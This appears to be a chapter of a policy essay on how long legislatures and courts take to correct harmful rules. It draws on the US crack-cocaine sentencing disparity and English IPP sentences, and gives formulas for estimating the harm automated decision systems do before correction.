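In October 1986, a few months after the basketball player Len Bias died of an overdose, Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for five grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine, and the same ten-year minimum for fifty grams of crack as for five kilograms of powder. The public alarm was mostly about crack, although Bias had taken powder, as the think tank R Street Institute's *The EQUAL Act and the Federal Cocaine Sentencing Disparity* points out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Crack Cocaine Offenses and the First Step Act of 2018* (2021), Congress was worried that crack was cheaper, more potent and more addictive. In 1988 it added a five-year minimum for simple possession of crack, even for a first offence, which it did for no other drug.

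Congress sets these minimums by statute. The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes guidelines that recommend a range of sentences for each offence within the limits of the statute. A change to the guidelines takes effect unless Congress passes a law to stop it. In February 1995 the Commission reported to Congress that crack and powder were forms of the same drug, and in May it proposed equal penalties. In October Congress blocked the proposed guideline, the first time it had blocked one, and did not change the statute.

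The courts did not correct the disparity any faster. In 1994 a federal judge in Missouri ruled that it denied Edward Clary, a Black defendant, the equal protection of the law, and sentenced him under the penalties for powder cocaine. An appeals court reversed the ruling. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, so judges could depart from the recommended ranges, but they still had to apply the mandatory minimum sentences.

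The Commission repeated its criticism in reports in 1997, 2002 and 2007. *Policy Brief on EQUAL Act* (Chau, Howard and Melo, 2024) describes two bills that failed in the meantime. The earlier one, in 2001, would have reduced the ratio to 20-to-1, close to the ratio Congress accepted nine years later. In November 2007 the Commission lowered the guideline ranges for crack, and this time Congress did not block the change.

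In August 2010 the Fair Sentencing Act raised the thresholds for crack to 28 and 280 grams, a ratio of about 18-to-1, and abolished the special minimum for possession. The act was not retroactive, and under an 1871 federal law, offences committed before a penalty is changed still carry the earlier penalty unless Congress indicates otherwise.

Some judges therefore kept imposing the old minimums on people who had committed their offences before the act but were sentenced after it. In *Dorsey v. United States*, in June 2012, the Supreme Court ruled that the new thresholds applied to these defendants. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act of 2018 Resentencing Provisions Retroactivity Data Report* (2022) covers people who later won a shorter sentence. Of these, 222 had received their original sentence in fiscal year 2011, which began two months after the act, 50 in 2012, and only four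 after that. The drop after *Dorsey* suggests that the ruling, more than the act itself, ended the old practice.

| Date | Event | Time since the 1986 act |
|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | Congress sets the 100-to-1 ratio | 0 |
| February 1995 | The Commission reports against it | 8 years 4 months |
| October 1995 | Congress blocks equal guidelines | 9 years |
| November 2007 | The Commission lowers the guideline ranges | 21 years |
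| August 2010 | Fair Sentencing Act: 18-to-1 for future sentences | 23 years 9 months |
| June 2012 | *Dorsey* settles which cases count as future ones | 25 years 8 months |
| December 2018 | First Step Act extends the 2010 change to earlier sentences | 32 years 2 months |
| June 2021 | *Terry* excludes people convicted over the smallest amounts | 34 years 8 months |

If the Commission's first report counts as recognition, detection took 8 years and 4 months, ruling took 15 years and 5 months, and compliance took 1 year and 11 months. The total delay, τ, is 25 years and 8 months, more than seven times as long as Robodebt's. As with Robodebt, the longest stage came after an official body had described the fault in writing.

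These dates are based on 18-to-1 being the correct ratio. Under the Commission's 1995 standard of equal penalties, the wrongful decisions have never stopped, and τ is more than forty years.

### Relief for people already in prison

A guideline change can quickly affect past sentences. The U.S. Sentencing Commission made its 2007 change retroactive from March 2008, four months after it took effect, and did the same in November 2011 for the guidelines it had rewritten to match the Fair Sentencing Act. It also publishes estimates of how many prisoners a retroactive change would help, and it produced two in the months before the 2011 change.

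But a guideline cannot override a statute. If a prisoner was serving a ten-year mandatory minimum and the new guidelines recommended seven years, the judge still could not go below ten. Courts had classed some other prisoners as career offenders because of two earlier convictions for drugs or violence. Most of them did not benefit from the new guidelines, because a separate guideline set their sentencing ranges.

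Congress removed the statutory obstacle in December 2018. Section 404 of the First Step Act let courts resentence people as if the 2010 thresholds had been in force when they committed the offence. The prisoner, the prosecutor, the director of federal prisons or the court itself could start the process. In practice, prisoners usually had to ask, making up 88 per cent of the origins that courts cited for successful motions. Courts never cited the director. The Commission does not collect data on refusals, so the success rate is unknown.

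Courts had to reopen federal sentences one at a time. An automated institution that has kept its records should be able to rerun every past decision under the corrected rule and write to the people whose outcomes would change, including those who never knew they had a claim.

The 2018 act also had a gap. Tarahrick Terry had pleaded guilty in 2008 to possessing a small, unspecified amount of crack with intent to distribute it, and received 188 months as a career offender. Such small amounts had never carried a minimum sentence, so the 2010 act had not changed the penalty for them. The Supreme Court held unanimously in *Terry v. United States* that he did not qualify, although people with larger amounts did. Four senators who had led the drafting told the Court they had meant to include everyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepted the Court's reading of the text, but wrote that the 2018 act left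 some people behind.

#### The position in 2026

The EQUAL Act would abolish the remaining disparity and let everyone with an old crack sentence apply for a new one, including people in Terry's position. The House of Representatives passed it by 361 votes to 66 in September 2021, but it stalled in the Senate. Its sponsors tried again in 2023 without success. The 18-to-1 ratio was still in force when the ABA Journal reviewed its history in 2025.

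Chau and colleagues quote the Commission's 2022 estimate that the bill would shorten the sentences of 827 newly convicted people a year by an average of 31 months. On those figures, each year of delay adds about 2,100 years of prison sentences. The current number is probably lower, since federal crack convictions fell from 1,099 in 2022 to 858 in 2023. The Commission also estimated that 7,644 people already in prison would get an average of 73 months off, or about 46,500 years in total, though that total shrinks as they serve their time.

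Presidents and their officials have acted faster than Congress, but their corrections have been partial or easy to undo. In December 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland told federal prosecutors to treat crack cocaine like powder cocaine. His successor, Pam Bondi, cancelled the instruction in a footnote on her first day in office, in February 2025. President Joe Biden's commutations of January 2025 were more durable, but only some of the nearly 2,500 people they covered had received their drug sentences under the disparity.

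The First Step Act also reduced several other penalties, including those for repeat drug offenders, but only for people who had not yet been sentenced. Many judges dealt with the resulting inequality through compassionate release, which allows a shorter sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons". They reasoned that a large gap between a prisoner's sentence and the current penalty could be such a reason. In May 2026, the Supreme Court decided in *Rutherford v. United States* that such a gap could not qualify.

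Jacob Sullum tells this story in Reason's *Why prisoners continue to serve sentences that Congress has deemed unjust* (2026). One of the three dissenters was Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who had faced the problem as a trial judge. In July 2018, she sentenced Keith Young to twenty years in a case involving a kilogram of heroin. Five months later, Congress reduced the penalties for repeat offenders.

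### How much late relief could still save

The courts' total reductions in crack sentences roughly show how much a late correction can still achieve. The figures for the two guideline changes come from FWD.us' *The Case for Clemency* (2024). FWD.us campaigns for fewer people in prison, but it took the numbers from the Commission's reports.

| Change | Reductions granted | Average reduction | Total |
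|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 guidelines | 16,511 | 26 months | 35,774 years |
| Guidelines following the Fair Sentencing Act | 7,748 | 30 months | 19,370 years |
| Section 404 of the First Step Act | 4,226 | 72 months | 25,356 years |
| All three | 28,485 | | 80,500 years |

The section 404 figures run to September 2021. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step Act of 2018 Resentencing Provisions Retroactivity Data Report* (2021) counted 3,705 reductions through September 2020, with the same average. Using that count would make the total about 77,400 years. So courts were still granting hundreds of reductions in the third year after the law passed. Neither total includes the 30,852 reductions, averaging 25 months, that resulted from a 2014 change to the guidelines for all drugs, because that change was not specifically about crack.

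The total is approximate because the Commission could measure the reduction in only 2,858 of the 4,226 section 404 cases, and the calculation assumes that the others were similar. In 157 of the others, the documents recorded only a change to supervision after release, and leaving them out would lower the total by about 940 years. Some prisoners probably received more than one reduction, so 28,485 is the number of reductions, not people.

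A year off a sentence also saves less than a year in prison, because federal prisoners can earn about 15 per cent off for good conduct. For the guidelines that followed the Fair Sentencing Act, the Commission estimated a saving of 14,333 years in prison, about a quarter less than the 19,370 in the table. If the same ratio held for the other changes, the total saving would be about 60,000 years in prison.

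#### The time that relief cannot return

None of these totals includes time that people had already served. Suppose a prisoner receives fifteen years under the old rule and would have received ten under the new one. Relief in the eighth year can still remove all five excess years. At the end of the thirteenth year, it can remove two. After the fifteenth year it can remove nothing, and the prisoner never appears in the statistics on relief.

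The people who did get relief under section 404 were, on average, 32 years old when first sentenced and 46 when a court reduced their sentences. Their average sentence fell from 23.5 years to about 17.4. Since about fourteen years had passed, the average recipient still had time left to serve even on the reduced sentence. Relief seems to have come soon enough to remove most of the excess for this group because their sentences were exceptionally long. Anyone who received a five-year minimum in 1995 had left prison long before Congress acted.

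The Commission's data on the original sentences show how long the recipients waited. The data cover 4,176 people and use fiscal years, which end in September.

| Year of original sentence | People | Shortest wait until the First Step Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1989–1994 | 112 | 24 years |
| 1995–1999 | 333 | 19 years |
| 2000–2004 | 719 | 14 years |
| 2005–2009 | 2,191 | 9 years |
| 2010–2016 | 821 | 6 years for all but four people |

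The median recipient was originally sentenced in 2007 and had waited between eleven and twelve years. More than one in ten recipients had waited at least nineteen years. They all then had to wait for a court to grant the motion.

At least 4,011 of these people, or 96 per cent, received their original sentences after the Commission proposed equal penalties in May 1995. The share would be lower if the data included everyone who had finished their sentences before 2018, since those sentenced earlier had more time to finish. Even so, acting on the 1995 proposal could have prevented the excess entirely for thousands of people still in prison in 2018.

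Norm Brown is not in these figures either. He asked for clemency in 2002 and 2010, and the government refused both times. He left prison in November 2015, after almost 25 years, through a clemency programme that President Barack Obama had started the year before. About 35,000 prisoners sent in questionnaires for that programme, and some 3,500 lawyers volunteered to help them.

#### Whether early release led to more crime

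The evidence here does not support delaying releases for fear of new crimes. FWD.us cites the Commission's studies of the 2007 guidelines, the guidelines that followed the Fair Sentencing Act and the 2014 guidelines for all drugs. In each study, people released early were about as likely to reoffend as comparable people who had served their full terms.

These results suggest that a corrector can reopen thousands of old decisions case by case without making the public less safe, and that Congress could have allowed the same review in 2010 with little extra risk. They do not show that releasing everyone would have been equally safe, because judges could refuse a reduction to anyone they thought dangerous.

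### Indeterminate sentences in England and Wales

One type of prison sentence in England and Wales shows what can happen when a harm has no set end date. A 2003 act created imprisonment for public protection (IPP), which courts used from April 2005 for offenders they considered dangerous. An IPP sentence has a minimum term but no maximum. After the minimum term, the prisoner must persuade the Parole Board that release is safe. Released prisoners remain under supervision, and the authorities can recall them to prison.

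Courts used imprisonment for public protection (IPP) far more than the government had expected, and prisons could not provide enough of the courses that prisoners needed to show they had changed. In 2008 Parliament restricted the sentence to more serious cases. That September the chief inspectors of prisons and probation reported that the system could not cope with IPP. In May 2012 Parliament passed an act that abolished IPP for new convictions from that December, but it did not change sentences already imposed.

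If the inspectors' report counts as recognition, detection took 3 years and 5 months, ruling 3 years and 8 months, and compliance 7 months. The total of 7 years and 8 months is less than a third of the American delay. Repair has gone much worse. IPP prisoners have no release date, whereas American prisoners with excessive crack sentences usually did. Such harm grows with the number of people still in prison, even when courts make no new decisions, and needs a separate formula.

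More than 800 people were still in prison on IPP sentences in August 2026, according to a Ministry of Justice figure cited in Shead's *More than 800 prisoners still serving indefinite IPP sentences* (2026). This figure probably covers only people who have never been released. The ministry's earlier statistics counted recalled prisoners separately, and they outnumbered those never released. *Andy Burnham vows to end indefinite IPP prison sentences* (The News International, 2026) mentions thousands of recalls since the sentence was introduced.

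Parliament provided some relief with a 2024 act that shortened the time people must spend under supervision before it can end, which also reduces their risk of recall. The Justice Gap's *25 IPPs referred to Court of Appeal this year* reports that the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent 25 IPP cases back to the courts in 2026. That is a small number when hundreds of people have never been released.

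On 30 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to end IPP sentences before the next election. *Prime Minister blocks hundreds more criminals from sentencing changes* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) acknowledges that some people have been in prison for nearly twenty years and have served their sentences "many times over". It says work will begin immediately but "will take time". Most of the announcement was about keeping other offenders in prison for longer, presumably because relief for prisoners is easier to defend when it is announced alongside tougher measures.

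The Howard League, a penal reform charity, welcomed the decision as long overdue and said that ministers now had to prepare people for release after years in prison. Repair therefore takes time even when everyone agrees on it, and it was still incomplete in December 2026, fourteen years after the abolition took effect.

### Legitimate deliberation and plain delay

A serious objection to using these histories as a guide to oversight latency is that Congress knew about the 100-to-1 ratio. It received the Commission's advice in 1995 and rejected it within months. Elected legislators are entitled to disagree with expert advisers about how severely to punish a crime, and taking time over such a question can be legitimate deliberation. That defense doesn't apply to a delay in fixing a software error that miscalculates people's income.

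Some people still defend a disparity on its merits. William Otis, a former federal prosecutor, told the ABA Journal that 18-to-1 is about right, because sellers can get crack to minors more easily and its effect is more sudden and intense. James Felman, a lawyer who testified to Congress for the 2010 reform, replied that he knew of no other drug that the law punishes according to how people take it. Forty-one states make no distinction between crack and powder, so a drug law can work without a disparity. Those states did not necessarily correct an error, however, because many of them may never have had a disparity.

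The objection is convincing for the years when Congress was divided over the right penalty. Counting all of that time as delay assumes that the Commission was right from the start. But the objection explains much less of what happened after August 2010. By then Congress had decided that the old thresholds were too low, and it still took more than eight years to apply that judgment to people already in prison. The British Parliament likewise abolished a sentence it thought was bad but left people serving it.

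Legislators can have other reasons for leaving old sentences alone, such as court workloads or victims' wish for a final outcome. Sullum says the practice "makes no logical or moral sense", but he also attributes it to politically convenient compromises. Such a compromise can do some good if it gets a bill passed sooner. Federal courts were sentencing roughly 5,000 people a year for crack offences in the 2000s. If a demand for retroactive relief had delayed the Fair Sentencing Act by two years, about 10,000 more people would have faced sentencing under the old thresholds. The sponsors may have been right to accept a bill without retroactive relief in 2010, but that doesn't explain why Congress took until 2018 to add it.

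Some of the time a reform spends waiting is delay rather than deliberation. After the House voted on the EQUAL Act in 2021, the Senate never voted on it. Hearings, reports and votes are evidence of deliberation, while years in which a bill simply waits are delay. People affected by the rule are harmed by the wait in both cases, so anyone deciding how fast an automated process may run should plan for the whole period, even if part of it was legitimate.

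### How far the comparison holds

Two famous injustices are a biased sample. Kyle O'Dowd of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the ABA Journal that hardly any other issue had galvanised the legal profession as much as the crack disparity. Errors that a legislature corrects within a year rarely become famous, so the typical delay is probably shorter. Prisoners also have little political influence, and legislators may respond faster to patients or pensioners. But the sample also leaves out bad rules that nobody has challenged successfully, and some of those may have lasted even longer.

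Regulators and courts can also stop many errors in automated institutions without the legislature, which is the slowest to correct them. Even a legislature can act quickly when the government wants it to, as Australia's did over the misallocated earnings.

The comparison is more convincing for rules that only a legislature can change and that the institution, or a large part of the public, defends. An insurer's lawful but harmful screening rule could easily become such a case. In crack sentencing, early knowledge of the problem did not lead to early correction, and the courts kept applying the rule while the argument continued. They sentenced roughly 75,000 people for crack offences between the Commission's first report and the 2010 act, though the disparity did not affect every sentence. An institution that makes 20,000 decisions a week reaches that number in its fourth week.

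### A range for planning

The stages of the two cases compare as follows:

| Stage | Crack cocaine, United States | IPP, England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 years 4 months | 3 years 5 months |
| Ruling | 15 years 5 months | 3 years 8 months |
| Compliance | 1 year 11 months | 7 months |
| Total delay, τ | 25 years 8 months | 7 years 8 months |
| Repair | 6 years 6 months until the First Step Act | 14 years so far |

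If stopping an error requires a contested new law, a planner can reasonably allow four to fifteen years between recognition of the error and passage of the law. Detecting the error adds to that time, but detection should be much faster in an institution that audits its decisions at random. People already harmed may have to wait another six to fourteen years, or longer, unless the law also reopens past decisions. Two cases are too few to estimate an average or a probability, so testing a proposed process against both ends of the range makes more sense than picking a number in the middle.

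Shorter estimates of delay are appropriate where another body has the power to make the correction. The Commission took four months to make its own 2007 change retroactive, although that change came twelve years after Congress blocked its first attempt. The Supreme Court settled who could benefit from the 2010 act in just under two years, and from the 2018 act in two and a half. For a new law that hardly anyone opposes, one year is a plausible but optimistic assumption.

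A process that would do unacceptable harm in four years should not depend on a legislature to stop it. Even at the four-year end of the range, the ruling time alone would be about 208 weeks, longer than Robodebt's entire 177-week delay.

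## Calculating the harm done before correction

An institution can estimate the harm from an undiscovered error by assuming a plausible error share and a plausible delay. The formulas are simple models, more useful for comparing different paces or delays than for predicting an exact total.

### One-off harms at a steady pace

Some wrongful decisions do all their harm at once, such as a fine that someone pays and never gets back. Let h be the harm from one such decision. At a decision rate r and an error share q, an institution makes q × r wrongful decisions a week. Over a delay of τ weeks, the accumulated harm is

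H = q × h × r × τ.

For example, an agency that makes 1,000 decisions a week, gets 5 per cent of them wrong and takes 40 weeks to stop will make 2,000 wrong decisions. If each costs someone £300, the harm, H, is £600,000.

Because the four quantities are multiplied together, a tenfold rise in pace increases the harm as much as a tenfold rise in delay. If the pace rises k-fold, latency must fall to τ/k to keep H the same, so an agency that speeds up tenfold would need correction in four weeks instead of 40. Liu calls slow governance a risk multiplier, not a substitute for the underlying harms. Delay is also a multiplier in the formula, so it does no harm when q is zero.

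### When the cases run out

This formula overestimates the harm if the institution finishes all its cases before correction arrives. With N cases in all,

H = q × h × min(rτ, N),

where min means the smaller of the two numbers.

Suppose there are 500,000 cases and correction takes 150 weeks. For the pace, take Robodebt's before and after automation:

| | 20,000 decisions a year | 20,000 decisions a week |
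|---|---|---|
| Time to decide every case | 25 years | 25 weeks |
| Cases decided in 150 weeks | About 58,000 | 500,000 |
| Wrongful decisions if q is 10 per cent | About 5,800 | 50,000 |

The pace rises 52-fold, but the harm rises only about 8.7-fold because the faster process has no cases left after week 25. Cutting the delay from 150 weeks to 75, or even to 30, would therefore not save anyone from a wrongful decision. Below 25 weeks, each further week cut spares 20,000 people a decision. The delay would have to be less than three weeks to bring the harm down to the slower process's level.

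A planner should use the average pace over the whole period, since a peak week can mislead. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues report in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* that the department forecast 783,000 Robodebt assessments for 2016–17, or about 15,000 a week. At that pace, the 500,000 cases would take 33 weeks.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, nearly ran out of cases in 2025. HMRC also pays Child Benefit, and it compared claims with airline data to find parents who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended each parent's payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and then asked for proof that the parent lived in Britain. Staff opened the enquiries by hand, but the data match largely determined whom they investigated.

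After its first checks, HMRC had 38,460 matches to investigate. It had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by the end of October, when it stopped opening enquiries. It had opened 5,240 enquiries in its busiest week, and at that pace it would have gone through the remaining matches in under three weeks, so a decision to stop in late November would not have prevented any suspensions.

### A process that is still growing

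Many institutions start a new process slowly and then speed up. If the pace begins at r₀ and grows at a steady rate g per week, it reaches r₀ × exp(gt) after t weeks, where exp is the exponential function. Adding up the decisions from the first error to the correction gives

H = (q h r₀ / g)(exp(gτ) − 1).

Take a process that starts at 1,000 decisions a week, gets 5 per cent wrong and grows by 2 per cent a week, which doubles its pace about every 35 weeks:

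| Delay | Wrongful decisions at a steady pace | Wrongful decisions with growth |
|---|---|---|
| 50 weeks | 2,500 | About 4,300 |
| 100 weeks | 5,000 | About 16,000 |

With growth, doubling the delay from 50 to 100 weeks multiplies the harm by 3.7. An extra week of delay adds about 136 wrongful decisions at week 50 and about 369 at week 100. No process can grow like this forever, so the limit of N cases still applies.

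Real growth is rarely so smooth. HMRC opened an average of 286 enquiries a week for seven weeks, then 1,438 in the week of 15 September and 5,240 in the week of 20 October. If the pace had risen by the same percentage every week, HMRC would have opened about 12,700 enquiries in the last six of those weeks. It actually opened 21,428, because a large part of the increase came in the first week. Where weekly counts exist, adding them up is better than fitting a curve.

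HMRC opened enquiries faster just as it was realising that something was wrong, with about 41 per cent of them opened in the two weeks from 13 October. If it had kept to its early pace for the full fourteen weeks, it would have suspended payments to only about 4,000 people.

### Harms that last

A stopped benefit or a prison term does harm every week until it ends. Let c be the cost of one wrongful decision per week. By the time of the correction, a person wronged at the start has suffered for τ weeks, and a person wronged at the end has hardly suffered at all. At a steady pace the average is τ/2. Since there are q × r × τ such people,

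H = q r c τ² / 2,

as long as each harm would outlast the delay. Doubling the delay quadruples the harm, because twice as many people suffer for twice as long on average. An agency that wrongly stops 100 benefits a week for 20 weeks deprives people of 20,000 weekly payments. If it continues for 40 weeks, the number is 80,000. At £27.05 a week, the 2026–27 rate of Child Benefit for a first child, the loss rises from £541,000 to £2.16 million.

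This formula overestimates the harm when the pace is rising. The National Audit Office lists how many enquiries HMRC had open each week. If payments stayed suspended while an enquiry was open, claimants had gone without about 83,000 weeks of payments by the end of October. Most of the suspensions came late, so the average one had lasted only about three and a half weeks. If the same number had been spread evenly over fourteen weeks, the total would have been twice as high.

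#### What late relief can still save

The corrector may also reopen past decisions and end the harm they are still doing. Suppose each harm would last for a time D if nobody intervened, and the corrector ends all of them at τ. What this saves depends on whether D is shorter or longer than the delay:

- If D is shorter than τ, the people wronged earliest have nothing left to save. Only those wronged within the last D weeks are still suffering, with D/2 left on average, so relief saves q r c D²/2.
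- If D is longer than τ, everyone is still suffering, with D − τ/2 left on average. Relief saves q r c (Dτ − τ²/2).

For example, suppose an institution makes 500 wrongful decisions a year, each of which does harm for five years:

| Delay | Total harm without relief | Harm that relief saves | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5,000 years | 4,000 years | 80% |
| 5 years | 12,500 years | 6,250 years | 50% |
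| 10 years | 25,000 years | 6,250 years | 25% |
| 20 years | 50,000 years | 6,250 years | 12.5% |

Once the delay exceeds five years, the amount of relief stops changing. Correction after 20 years gives exactly as much relief as correction after five, but the irreparable harm grows from 6,250 years to 43,750. Large totals of relief, such as the years that courts took off crack sentences, are therefore not evidence that the correction came in time.

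The formulas treat relief as immediate. If relief takes a further repair time R, it prevents that much less of each harm, so D − R replaces D in both formulas. In the two-year example, a one-year repair time would reduce the saving from 4,000 years to 3,000. If R is longer than D, relief saves nothing.

Some harms have no end date, such as the indeterminate prison sentences that English and Welsh courts once imposed. Everyone wronged before the correction then goes on suffering until relief arrives, and the total is

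q r c τ (τ/2 + R).

With 500 wrongful sentences a year, four years of latency and four of repair, the total is 12,000 person-years of harm, of which 8,000 come after the courts have stopped imposing the sentence. Each year of repair adds twice as much harm as the average year of latency, because all 2,000 people are already serving the sentence when repair begins. The total is an upper estimate if some people are released before relief arrives, for example on parole.

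### When a faster system does less harm

These comparisons so far keep q the same when the pace rises, but automation might reduce errors. With the same delay, the same harm per decision and plenty of cases, a faster system does less harm if

q₁ / q₀ < r₀ / r₁,

where 0 marks the slower system and 1 the faster one. A tenfold rise in pace therefore breaks even only if the error share falls to a tenth.

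The condition is easier to meet when the faster process runs out of cases before the correction. In the example with 500,000 cases, it decides 8.7 times as many as the slower process before correction, so its error share must be below about 11.5 per cent of the slower one's. If staff get 20 per cent of decisions wrong and software gets 2 per cent wrong, the staff make about 11,500 wrongful decisions in the 150 weeks and the software makes 10,000, even though it decides every case. If both would finish before the correction, any fall in the error share meets the condition.

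Falls that large seem hard to achieve by adding AI review to an existing process. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a scheme in which AI flags possible errors in American food benefits and a human reviewer tries to correct them. In its main setting, the AI flags 80 per cent of detectable errors and reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, which removes 64 per cent of detectable errors. That would justify only a 2.8-fold rise in pace even if every error were detectable, and the AI cannot detect some kinds of error however well it works. Raising its detection rate from 60 to 100 per cent increased the number of jurisdictions that met the study's target only from 17 to 21. When unflagged cases also received ordinary review, the same change raised the number from 25 to 27.

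Speeding up can also increase the share of decisions that are wrong. In HMRC's pilot, 39 per cent of the claimants whose payments it suspended turned out to be eligible, compared with 59 per cent in the first full rollout. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and their temporary replacements could not check for continuing employment in Britain, so HMRC moved that check to the end of the process. At the pilot's rate, about 9,200 suspensions would have been wrongful, but the National Audit Office counts 14,156. HMRC attributes the higher share of eligible claimants to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which probably made approval easier.

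#### The harm done by waiting

Slow decisions also hurt people, and an estimate that leaves this out is biased against automation. Most Americans who appeal against a refusal of disability benefits wait more than a year for a final decision. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) reports that 109,725 people died while waiting for a decision on their appeal between 2008 and 2019, and about 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while waiting between 2014 and 2019. Many applicants were already seriously ill or short of money, so the delay did not necessarily cause these deaths and bankruptcies. CBS News reports that 49 per cent of the people whose appeals concluded between 2008 and 2019 eventually won. Some may have won because they became sicker while waiting, but the figure suggests that a slow process can also make many errors.

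Researchers can sometimes measure the harm from a delay directly. *Waiting times for health services, health, and labour market outcomes* cites a Norwegian study by Godøy and colleagues on waits for orthopaedic surgery. Waiting ten days longer led to 8.7 more days off work over the next five years, or about six days for each extra week of waiting. The extra ten days also raised the chance of entering a permanent disability programme by 0.4 percentage points.

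The estimate can also include the harm from waiting. If N people are in the queue at the start and the system processes r people a week, clearing the queue takes N/r weeks. The average person waits half that time, so the total wait is N²/(2r) person-weeks. A faster system does less harm overall when the harm it prevents by shortening waits is greater than the extra harm from its errors.

Suppose 100,000 people have applied for a benefit. Staff would decide 1,000 cases a week and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of applicants. Software would decide 10,000 a week but wrongly refuse 8 per cent. In both cases, a court corrects the wrongful refusals in week 100.

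| | Staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Time to clear the queue | 100 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Total wait for a first decision | 5,000,000 weeks | 500,000 weeks |
| Wrongful refusals | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Average wait from refusal to correction | 50 weeks | 95 weeks |
| Total wait after wrongful refusals | 250,000 weeks | 760,000 weeks |
| Both waits together | 5,250,000 weeks | 1,260,000 weeks |

The software does much less harm despite the same latency and a higher error share. Even if only half of the applicants were entitled to the benefit, and so only they lost anything by waiting, the software would still cause about 1 million lost weeks, compared with 2.75 million under the alternative.

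This argument applies to systems that give people something they are waiting for. Speed doesn't help people who receive a debt notice or have a payment suspended, though it may benefit taxpayers. HMRC estimates that its first rollout saved £60 million before costs, or about £4,200 for each eligible claimant whose payments it suspended. The rollout was therefore better than doing nothing unless suspending an eligible claimant did more than £4,200 of harm on average. But HMRC could have kept the employment check at the start, which would have spared many eligible claimants and probably preserved most of the savings. A fast process should be compared with the best available alternative, which is seldom to do nothing.

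### Shared and scattered errors

Two processes with the same average harm can carry very different risks. Suppose each of 100,000 decisions has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The number of wrongful decisions will usually be between 4,860 and 5,140. If all 100,000 instead depend on one rule that has a 5 per cent chance of being unlawful, the average is still 5,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000, so a planner needs to know the worst case as well as the average.

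In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use a simulation to compare independent AI agents with agents that share one underlying model. The independent agents' errors largely averaged out as the group grew, but the agents with a shared model needed about five times as large a reserve against bad outcomes. The simulation's parameters are illustrative, so the general pattern matters more than the exact multiple.

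In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the use of a single algorithm by many employers, partly because discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome depends directly on one ranking. If so, a shared fault may have a shorter latency than separate faults at each employer, and a single change could end it. But a fault that is easy to detect can still persist if the institution defends its method, as Australia's government did with Robodebt.

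Using several different models does not ensure that their errors will be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against the 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

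They also simulated twenty employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, whereas independent random choices would have left out fewer than 1 per cent. Multiplying a fixed h by the number of rejections underestimates this kind of harm, because the twentieth rejection is worse when the applicant has no other employer to try.

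Errors can also spread when one unreviewed action feeds into another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models this by multiplying the harm per unreviewed action by 1 + βa, where a is the unreviewed share of actions and β is the strength of the spread. If β is 1.5, each unreviewed action does 2.5 times as much harm when nobody reviews any actions as it does when reviewers check nearly all of them.

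### Harms that money cannot measure

The value of h is often the weakest part of the estimate. Compensation can be an almost meaningless measure of harm, even though the institution has exact records of it. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 of the more than 14,000 people whose payments it had wrongly suspended. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to get anything. HMRC also repaid the missing benefits, so in its accounts the suspensions cost families almost nothing, although some had described sudden hardship and the stress of proving where they lived.

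The amount of money at stake is also a poor guide to harm when the people affected have very little. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that outdated software at Australia's employment department unlawfully cancelled over 1,000 jobseekers' payments. The ombudsman thought the effect on vulnerable people might have been "catastrophic".

For someone without savings, each week without money can also be worse than the last, as missed meals lead to debts and debts to eviction. In that case, c is not constant. If the harm to one person grows with the square of the time it lasts, the total harm grows with the cube of the delay, so doubling the delay multiplies it by eight.

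Nagaraj and Lee propose recording different harms in their own units, with a separate limit on each, because no exchange rate between them is acceptable to everyone. For irreversible harms, they set a limit that no gain elsewhere can offset. A benefits agency, for example, could report the number of people affected, the weeks they went without payment, the money they lost, and any evictions or hospital admissions. The formulas work for each of these separately. A planner who converts them into a single sum should publish the exchange rates so that others can substitute their own.

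### Stating the uncertainty

Nobody knows q and τ exactly, so a single figure for H gives a false impression of precision. An estimate is more honest with a low, a central and a high value for each. Suppose auditors check 200 randomly chosen decisions and find ten wrong. The best estimate of q is 5 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 9 per cent. If past cases suggest a delay of between 40 and 150 weeks, a process that makes 1,000 decisions a week has this range:

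| Estimate | Error share | Delay | Wrongful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5% | 40 weeks | 1,000 |
| Central | 5% | 80 weeks | 4,000 |
| High | 9% | 150 weeks | 13,500 |

Auditing 800 decisions instead of 200 would roughly halve the width of the interval for q, but it would not narrow the range for τ, which depends on who has the power to stop the process and whether the institution will resist.

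The definition of a wrongful decision can matter more than the size of the sample. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* mentions over 8,000 eligible claimants with suspended payments, while its full report gives a total of 14,156. The higher number includes 5,327 people whom HMRC removed after a simplified employment check that tended to favour the claimant. The error share is 37 per cent without these people and 59 per cent with them. HMRC thinks the law allowed it to suspend payments whenever eligibility was in question, so by its definition few of the suspensions may have been wrongful.

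An institution that uses one AI model to audit another may also underestimate q. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. Checking a sample by hand can show how large this bias is.

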